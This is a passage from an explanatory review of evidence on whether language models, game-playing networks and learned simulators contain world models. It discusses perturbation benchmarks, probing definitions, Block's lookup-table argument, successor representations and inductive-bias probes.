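|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 42.9 |
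| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 72.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 48.8 | 14.3 |

Vashistha and colleagues conclude from the last column that the models' internal world models are brittle. However, as in the compression test, a single mistake counts as a failure. Judging from the percentages, each original has about four altered versions. A model that answered each version correctly 71% of the time, independently, would get the original and all four altered versions right only 18% of the time, far less often than GPT-3.5 did. The alterations themselves did little harm, as no model scored more than six points lower on the altered conversations than on the originals, either in this set or in a larger computer-generated one.

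GPT-3.5 also did about as well when the change should reverse the answer (72%) as when it should not (69%), so it wasn't just repeating the old answer. The smallest Llama model was right on 96% of the questions where the correct answer was "no" and 11% of those where it was "yes". It evidently answered "no" nearly every time, which explains why the changes hardly affected its score.

Some errors may come from differences in how words are defined. In the answer key, "some" means "not all" and "or" excludes "both". A model that used the definitions from formal logic would lose marks even if it had tracked the objects perfectly.

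*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven reasoning models, with 14 to 120 billion weights, on deciding whether a set of logical conditions could all be true together. A model that answered "yes" also had to supply values that satisfied every condition, a requirement that can expose a habit of answering "yes". The experimenters could vary the number of essential and distracting conditions separately, which helps to distinguish a harder problem from a failure to ignore irrelevant information.

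### Changing the rules or the situation

Language models in 2023 did considerably worse when Wu and colleagues altered the rules of familiar tasks. Nobody appears to have repeated those tests on the general models of 2026. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks trained only on chess, testing them on Chess960, which randomises the starting positions, and on Horde, in which Black has a different objective. It checks separately whether the networks still make legal moves and whether they adapt their strategy, because a network could make legal moves without adapting.

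The best recent evidence on frontier models comes from *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 11 language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on saved games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, do research and fight. Each model read reports of the game so far and forecast quantities such as economic and military strength. It then read about an edit to the game, for instance to a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a rival, and forecast the same quantities again.

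The experimenters ran the game with and without the edit to measure its true effect. They also used placebo edits, whose effect was negligible or irrelevant. If d is the true effect of an edit and d̂ the effect that the model predicted, then

capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|.

Capture is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction of no effect. Suppose an edit raises a civilisation's score by 10 points and the model predicts a rise of 25. The direction is right, but the capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting no effect.

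| Model | Forecast without an edit | Direction of effect | Capture | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.65 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

A score of 0 means no better than extending the current trend in the first column and no better than chance in the second. Specificity is 0 if a model changes its forecasts as much after a placebo as after a real edit. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.12, which means that, on average, it changed its forecasts 88% as much after a placebo as after a real edit.

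Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but all 11 had negative capture on these games, and nine scored below −0.3. The game's randomness can't explain this, because predicting no effect would have scored 0. The models could also read the reports, since they made useful forecasts from them when there was no edit. Their strong reactions to placebos suggest they treated any mention of an edit as a sign that something important would change.

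GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with a manual of the game's rules and regularities and a set of tools, so part of its difficulty was that it lacked knowledge of this game or a good way to apply it. Li and colleagues had also changed how the computer players behave, so anything a model had read about ordinary Freeciv could have misled it. To limit the cost, they tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on only a tenth of the game positions, at medium reasoning effort.

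### Simulators that depend on colour

One way to test a learned simulator is to change how a scene looks without changing how anything in it moves. *stable-worldmodel* reports such tests on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. A planner tries 300 action sequences in the simulator, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, and generates new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds of this, it carries out the resulting actions in the real task.

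With the simulators LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM, the planner succeeded 94%, 78% and 92% of the time in situations taken from expert demonstrations like those used in training. In situations produced by random actions, with the same colours and shapes, it succeeded 50.8%, 50.8% and 20.0% of the time. These lower rates are the baseline for the other changes.

| Change | LeWM (%) | PLDM (%) | DINO-WM (%) |
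|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Background colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Agent's colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block's colour | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Agent's size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent's shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block's shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The background colour has no effect on how the block moves, so the new task is no harder physically. The goal is an image, so there is no written instruction to misread. The most likely explanation is a perception fault, in which the part of the network that converts images into an internal state puts the block or the agent in the wrong place. Even a simulator with a perfect model of motion would then plan badly. LeWM coped with backgrounds that were nearly white, as in training, or green, like the target, but its success rate collapsed on strong red, blue and purple, which supports this explanation.

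A new size or shape changes how the agent and the block touch, so those failures could be due to faulty perception, a faulty model of motion or both. A tester could separate these causes by giving the simulator the correct internal state and checking whether its predictions improve.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the round percentages suggest 50 attempts per change, which would give a rate of 20% a standard error of about six points. DINO-WM uses an image network that other researchers had already trained, but its baseline was too low to show whether that broader visual training protected it from changes of colour.

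### Pong with a vanishing ball

A simulator can also fail when the game stays the same and only the player changes. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied five agents that learn Pong partly by practising inside their own simulators. They froze each simulator and connected it to a separate controller that had learned on the real game.

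The simulators had produced consistent-looking games with their original players but made errors with the new one. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's simulator and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. DIAMOND's simulator lost the player's paddle, TWISTER's got collisions wrong, and STORM's failed to respond properly to the controller's actions. These are selected examples, and some faults occurred in several simulators.

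Lu and colleagues then trained a new player from scratch inside each frozen simulator and tested it on the real game. Scores range from −21, if the player loses every point, to 21.

| Agent | Original player | Player trained in the frozen simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

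Both players had the same Pong rules and graphics, so neither a harder game nor an unfamiliar image explains the difference. The simulators had errors that hardly mattered to the original players but ruined the training of new ones. The comparison uses only one training run per agent, but for each of the four agents that the researchers tested more widely, the new players also did worse than the originals in at least 22 of 26 Atari games.

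The ball's small size may be part of the cause. If it covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64×64 image, a simulator that leaves it out still gets 99.9% of the pixels right. Lu and colleagues trained new simulators with an extra penalty for errors in the ball's part of the image. In a separate test with three training runs per simulator, the penalty raised the average score by 6 to 12 points for every design except STORM, whose main fault was that it responded poorly to actions, but the best average was still only −1.0.

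Another possible cause is that the original agents kept correcting their simulators with new experience of the real game, so the simulators had to be accurate only for the situations the agents were facing at the time. When the researchers froze simulators partway through training, only two of the five agents clearly got worse, so the result only partly supports this explanation.

Commercial video generators also lose track of objects. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a scene in which three balls enter a tunnel in separate lanes. Google's Gemini Omni Flash showed them coming out in a tight cluster. In another scene, a ball is hidden under a cup, and a turntable carries the cup to the back. Seedance 2.5 animated the rotation correctly but then lifted the cup now at the front. It could render the movement, so it probably failed to update the hidden ball's position.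 However, the paper uses these examples to promote its own model, and a few chosen videos don't show how often such mistakes occur.

### Has robustness risen with capability?

Language models have probably become more robust to surface changes in text. In Golsefid's study, the two models with the highest scores on the unaltered problems were also the most stable under rewording, noise and irrelevant sentences. But o4-mini was no better than GPT-4o mini at objecting to impossible premises, and both did worse than Phi-4-mini.

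It is less clear whether more capable models are better at predicting the effects of edits. Li and colleagues list each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. Across the 11 models, this score has a correlation of about 0.6 with capture and 0.4 with direction. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

Further training can improve a model's scores on altered problems without making the model larger. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% on GSM-Symbolic, 70.7% after training on step-by-step solutions and 79.6% after training on the logical relationships in the problems. It attributes the last gain to genuine understanding, but the scores can't show that the model had stopped using heuristics. When Vashistha and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on altered conversations, the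 share of conversations for which it got every version right rose from 20% to 49%. Much of that gain may come from correcting a bias against answering "yes", since its accuracy on questions with that answer rose from 17% to 64%.

The evidence about reasoning concerns its form more than its length. On 30 game positions, Li and colleagues either had GPT-5.6 Sol fill in a table of intermediate predictions or had it write a program to simulate the game and ran the program 50 times. Both methods improved its predictions of the effects of edits, and the program helped more. Because the program was itself a model of the game, the improvement doesn't show that the network had a similar model inside it.

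The least tested question is whether better internal models have made language models more robust. Vashistha and colleagues switched off part of one layer at a time in Phi-3.5-mini and found that this sometimes raised its accuracy, which suggests that some layers interfere with correct answers. But the edit might also have changed how readily the model answers "yes". Beckmann and colleagues measured the small taxi network's internal map and its success rate on detours at several points in training. Nobody appears to have taken similar measurements of a general language model as it became more capable.

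## Can a large set of reliable heuristics be told apart from a world model?

Any perturbation test uses a finite number of situations, so a system with one rule for each situation could pass it. Robustness alone therefore can't prove that a system has a world model. How much this matters depends on how many rules a system would need, and on whether a large enough set of reliable rules is different from a world model.

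### The machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but Block thought it clearly had no intelligence. He concluded that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because intelligence depends on how a system processes information.

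The same argument applies to world models. A taxi with a separate table of turns for every combination of road closures would drive exactly like a taxi with a map.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. Its behaviour differs from a person's in at least one way, since it can't continue a conversation past a fixed length.

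Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose an interviewer has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn. After 30 turns there are 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. As with the turn tables for a large town, a real system would need a much more compact method. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But someone testing a real network can use the reply to rule out a complete table.

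Ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that a system has a world model. Llama3-8B does arithmetic with heuristics that are far more compact than a table of sums but don't amount to column addition.

The size argument also depends on the range of situations the system can handle, not the number someone has tried, because a table for 300 street closures is easy to store. A tester can estimate that range by drawing the closures at random after training has finished. A system that can handle only 99% of the possible closures has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, chance of passing 300 random ones. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the system can handle more than 99% of them. It isn't evidence about closures outside the range the tester drew from, and it doesn't show how the system handles the ones inside it.

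### Looking for the state inside the network

If behaviour can't settle the question, one option is to define a world model by what happens inside the system. Li and colleagues do this by splitting a network's computation in two. In the Othello network, let w be a game and α(w) the list of its moves, which is the network's input. The lower layers, f₁, turn the list into activations, and the upper layers, f₂, turn the activations into a prediction. Let φ(w) be the board that results from the game. The activations contain a world model if some function g can read the board from them:

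g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In practice this only has to hold approximately. Both g and φ must be simple, so that g can't compute the board by itself. g is often a linear probe.

Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the input. In Othello, a square outside the centre has a disc on it exactly when its label appears in the list of moves. A probe that finds the occupied squares has therefore found nothing that was not already in the input. The colours of the discs are harder to get.
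- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. If someone trains a network to say whether a review is favourable, it's no surprise that its activations contain that information.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, which researchers test by editing the activations.

The "learned" condition is easy to overlook. Other researchers have found that language models' activations represent the locations of places linearly. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words appear together already contain rough information about geography, so more work would be needed to show that the models had learned this representation.

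This definition separates Block's machine from a system that tracks the state, but it doesn't separate all the systems that perturbation tests are meant to distinguish. In the nine-intersection town, the taxi with the turn table and the taxi with the map both keep their position in a block counter and use it to choose turns. The definition treats them alike, although only the taxi with the map can handle a closure. Li and colleagues deliberately left the effects of actions for later work. A street plan that never changes is also hard to find with a probe, because the probe has no variation to track.

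Beckmann and colleagues take a related pair of conditions from the philosophers Nicholas Shea (2014) and Iwan Williams (2026). The relations between a system's internal states must correspond to the relations between the things they represent, and the system must use that correspondence. Tree rings meet the first condition, since their order matches the order of the years in which they grew, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of time.

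Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk taxi network meets both conditions, because it has an accurate map and uses it to choose moves. They also found that a linear readout of the intersection patterns predicted the latitude and longitude of unfamiliar intersections almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), but they did not show or claim that the network uses these coordinates.

Both sets of criteria allow a network to have a world model and compute it with heuristics, as the Othello network seems to do.

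### One scale or several abilities

Another view is that having a world model is a matter of degree, which depends on the range of changes a system can handle and can be judged without looking inside the system. On this view, the taxi with the turn table has more of a world model than the one with the route list, and the taxi with the map has more still.

The range of disruptions a taxi can handle is difficult to measure. Suppose 99% of disruptions in the town are single closures. A taxi with 12 extra turn tables, one for each closed street, would then cope 99% of the time, almost as often as the taxi with the map. If every combination of closures counted equally, the same taxi would cope with only 13 of the 4,096, including the one with no closures. Someone who wants a reliable taxi can choose weights that suit the town, but the score then depends on the town as well as the taxi.

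Even if a world model is defined by what is inside a network, whether the network has one can be a matter of degree. Li and colleagues describe "local" world models, which guide a network's output only in some situations. They suspect this is the most researchers can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Their example is a language model that represented the state of a small imaginary world described in its input, with no evidence that this representation mattered for other kinds of text.

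Beckmann and colleagues would replace the yes-or-no question with questions about separate abilities. For the taxi networks, these abilities are representing the map, locating the taxi on it and choosing a route to the destination. The table shows how a network can have one of these abilities without another. The last column gives the typical angle between the direction researchers set on a network's goal compass and the direction the taxi then took. If the compass had no effect, this angle would be about 90°.

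| Training | Streets recovered by probes | Intersections with the right legal moves encoded | Compass error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° |
| Noisy shortest paths | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° |
| Random walks, large network | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° |
| Random walks, small network | 81.9% | 96.9% | 17.3° |
| Random walks, small network, extra task | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6° |

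The two networks trained on efficient routes represent the streets poorly, but they do represent something useful about where the destination lies, so saying they have "no world model" would be misleading. The network in the last row was also trained to predict its own next internal state. It represents the streets best and loses track of its position only a sixth as often as the large network.

This approach is harder to apply outside navigation because there is no obvious list of abilities for, say, understanding a conversation. The original question also applies to each ability, since a goal compass could itself be a set of heuristics.

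### Would a world model amount to understanding?

People often care about world models because they think a system with one understands its domain. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that tracking objects, their states and the rules for how those states change may not be enough for understanding. They don't claim that AI systems are incapable of understanding.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives the example of a computer built from dominoes that pop back up after falling, which tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, the operator places 641 dominoes in the input stretch and tips over the first. A signal runs down one row of dominoes if the machine finds a divisor and down another if it doesn't. With 641, the dominoes in the divisor row never fall. A world model of the dominoes can explain this only by the fact that their neighbours didn't fall either,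 but a better explanation is that 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi similarly argue that a reader can check that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the last without knowing why the steps come in that order or which one contains the main idea. They also discuss Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they say that understanding the theory requires more than picturing the jumps. A person must also know that the theory was meant to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

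One reply is that a world model could include primality as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi object that this makes the idea of a world model so broad that it explains less and becomes harder to prove wrong. Their objection is fair if someone adds a concept like primality only after seeing the problem, but researchers can specify the concept in advance and then look for it, as they do with the board in Othello.

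The domino computer also shows that the more abstract model isn't always the more robust one. Suppose someone removes a domino and the machine can no longer detect divisibility by 3. It will then wrongly report that 9 is prime. A simulation of the dominoes would predict this mistake, but arithmetic alone would not. If the input changes and the machine stays intact, arithmetic gives the answer much faster than the simulation does. A perturbation test can therefore favour either model, depending on what the tester changes.

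### A table that adapts to some changes

Some systems are hard to classify because they fall between a table of answers and a map. The best-studied example is the successor representation, which comes from research on how people and machines learn from rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes it as a table M, in which the entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less.

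*Reward Bases* shows in a few lines of algebra why such a table is useful. Let r be the list of rewards in each state, T the table of probabilities for moving from one state to another in a single step, and γ a number up to 1 that discounts the future. The total reward V that the system can expect from each state is

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr,

where I is the identity matrix. The rewards stay separate from M, so the system can replace them and get correct values immediately. The single steps in T are mixed together in M, so a change to one of them can make many entries wrong.

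Suppose a building has two doors. Door 1 leads through corridor 1 to room 1, which contains 10 coins. Door 2 leads through corridor 2 to room 2, which contains 1 coin. With γ = 1, the row of M for door 1 contains a 1 for room 1 and a 0 for room 2, which are the expected numbers of visits to each room. Door 1 is therefore worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10 coins, and door 2 is worth 1 coin.

Now someone swaps the coins. The visitor finds out by starting in the corridors, without using the doors again. The table still predicts that door 1 leads to room 1, so door 1 is now worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 coin. Door 2 is worth 10 coins, so the visitor correctly switches to it.

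Suppose instead that the coins stay in place, but corridor 1 now leads to room 2 and corridor 2 to room 1. The visitor again learns this from the corridors. The rows for the corridors change, but the row for door 1 still predicts a visit to room 1, because the visitor has not walked through that door since the change. So the table still gives door 1 a value of 10, and the visitor chooses it and gets 1 coin.

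| What the visitor stores | After the coins move | After the corridors change |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each door | Wrong door | Wrong door |
| The successor representation | Right door | Wrong door |
| Each single step, combined when choosing | Right door | Right door |

In one experiment in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017), 58 participants watched sequences of three pictures that ended in rewards and said which starting picture they preferred. The experimenters then changed either the rewards or the links between the second and third pictures, and showed participants only those later parts of the sequences. Participants changed their preferences less after a change in links than after a change in rewards, and they took longer to answer.

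In the other experiment, people chose between rooms in a castle, and the analysis included 88 people. The odds that someone would correctly switch their first choice were a little under half as high after the routes changed as after the rewards changed.

People might find routes harder to learn than rewards, so Momennejad and colleagues added a condition to test this. They put a large new reward in a room that participants could already reach but had had no reason to choose. Participants had to learn only about the reward, but it changed the best choice in the middle of the route, and therefore where the opening choice would lead. The successor representation fails here too, because it stores what followed under the old choices. Participants did about as badly as they had when the routes changed.

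They still did much better than the successor representation would alone, since it predicts that nobody would switch after the routes changed. Of the models the researchers compared, only a mixture of the successor representation and step-by-step planning fitted the results. Later work has added to the evidence, though Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, note that it was still unknown how people acquire such a representation.

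Momennejad and colleagues call the successor representation a kind of world model because it predicts how often each future state will be visited in total, though not the sequence of steps. They point out that most earlier evidence for step-by-step planning came from experiments that changed the rewards, which can't distinguish such planning from use of the successor representation. A tester who wants evidence that a network has a map therefore needs to change the routes, not just the goals, without letting the network practise the whole trip afterwards.

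### Testing what a network learns next

A different kind of test measures what a network can learn from a few examples of a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read activations. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some conclusions over others when the data fit many of them. For example, if two lists of moves lead to the same board, someone who knows that moves produce a board should expect any new fact about the board to be the same for both lists.

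One way to test for a world model is to briefly train an already trained network on a small, artificial dataset whose answers depend only on the state, check how the network extends these answers to new inputs, and repeat the process with many such datasets.

Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence gave the positions of up to ten planets and their sun at regular intervals. The network predicted new orbits very accurately. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stayed still.

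Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and the sun is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network was more like Kepler or Newton. They trained it further on the forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

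The researchers then trained the model on the strength of the gravitational force in about 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. In five random samples, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

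The five formulas don't necessarily mean that the network applied five laws. The search returns a formula whether or not the predictions follow one, so noisy predictions could also produce five formulas.

The comparison with the simple method is also somewhat unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including the force at two points in each test system, which is enough to reveal the effect of the masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. The poor results on our own solar system are the best evidence that the network doesn't readily use Newton's law, because they rescaled the forces in that test so that the masses didn't matter.

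They also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw a planet's positions at 450 points in time, with a number for ten of them, and had to predict the other 440 numbers. The numbers were forces, but the prompt didn't say so. Most predictions were poor. Masses are constant within one solar system, so a model that applied the law of gravity would have needed only one of the ten numbers. Newer models may well do better.

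### Do better scores mean better transfer?

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 datasets. One score measures whether the network gives the same answer for different move lists that lead to the same board, and another measures whether it gives different answers for different boards. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

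The researchers then trained the networks on more natural tasks, such as deciding whether there are more black or white discs. Here "untrained" means a network had not previously been trained to predict moves. Mamba-2 is another network design for processing sequences.

| Network | Same board | Different boards | Accuracy on disc majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
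| Recurrent network, trained | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

Training the transformer to predict moves worsened one of its two probe scores and did not improve the other, but it made the transformer much better at counting discs. The probe therefore fails to measure something that helps a network with new tasks about the board.

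Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores also learned the natural tasks better, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 without giving their sign. They combine the two scores by dividing the first by one minus the second. Applying this formula to all ten networks in their tables reproduces correlations of the published size but in the opposite direction, with higher-scoring networks making more mistakes. The untrained recurrent network strongly influences this result because its combined score is about 23 and no other network exceeds 5. Among the five trained networks alone, the correlation with accuracy is still negative on all three tasks, but five networks are too few to show a trend.

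Part of the problem may be the random labels. A network that represents a board as a collection of discs will represent two boards that differ by one disc similarly. This similarity lowers its score on the probe, because the correct labels for those boards are unrelated.

Vafa and colleagues suggest another explanation: the networks group boards by their legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different ones. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They take this as a sign that the networks learn only as much of the board as they need to predict moves.

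Beckmann and colleagues disagree that such grouping counts against a world model, because the random-walk taxi network groups intersections in the same way and still distinguishes nearly all of them. After a few examples of a new task, such a network might give similar answers for similar intersections even though it represents them separately.

The probe also requires the tester to specify a world model in advance. If a network fails, it may have a different model, or it may have the right one in a form that a little extra training can't easily use. Applying the probe to the random-walk taxi network would help separate these explanations, because researchers already know it contains an accurate map.
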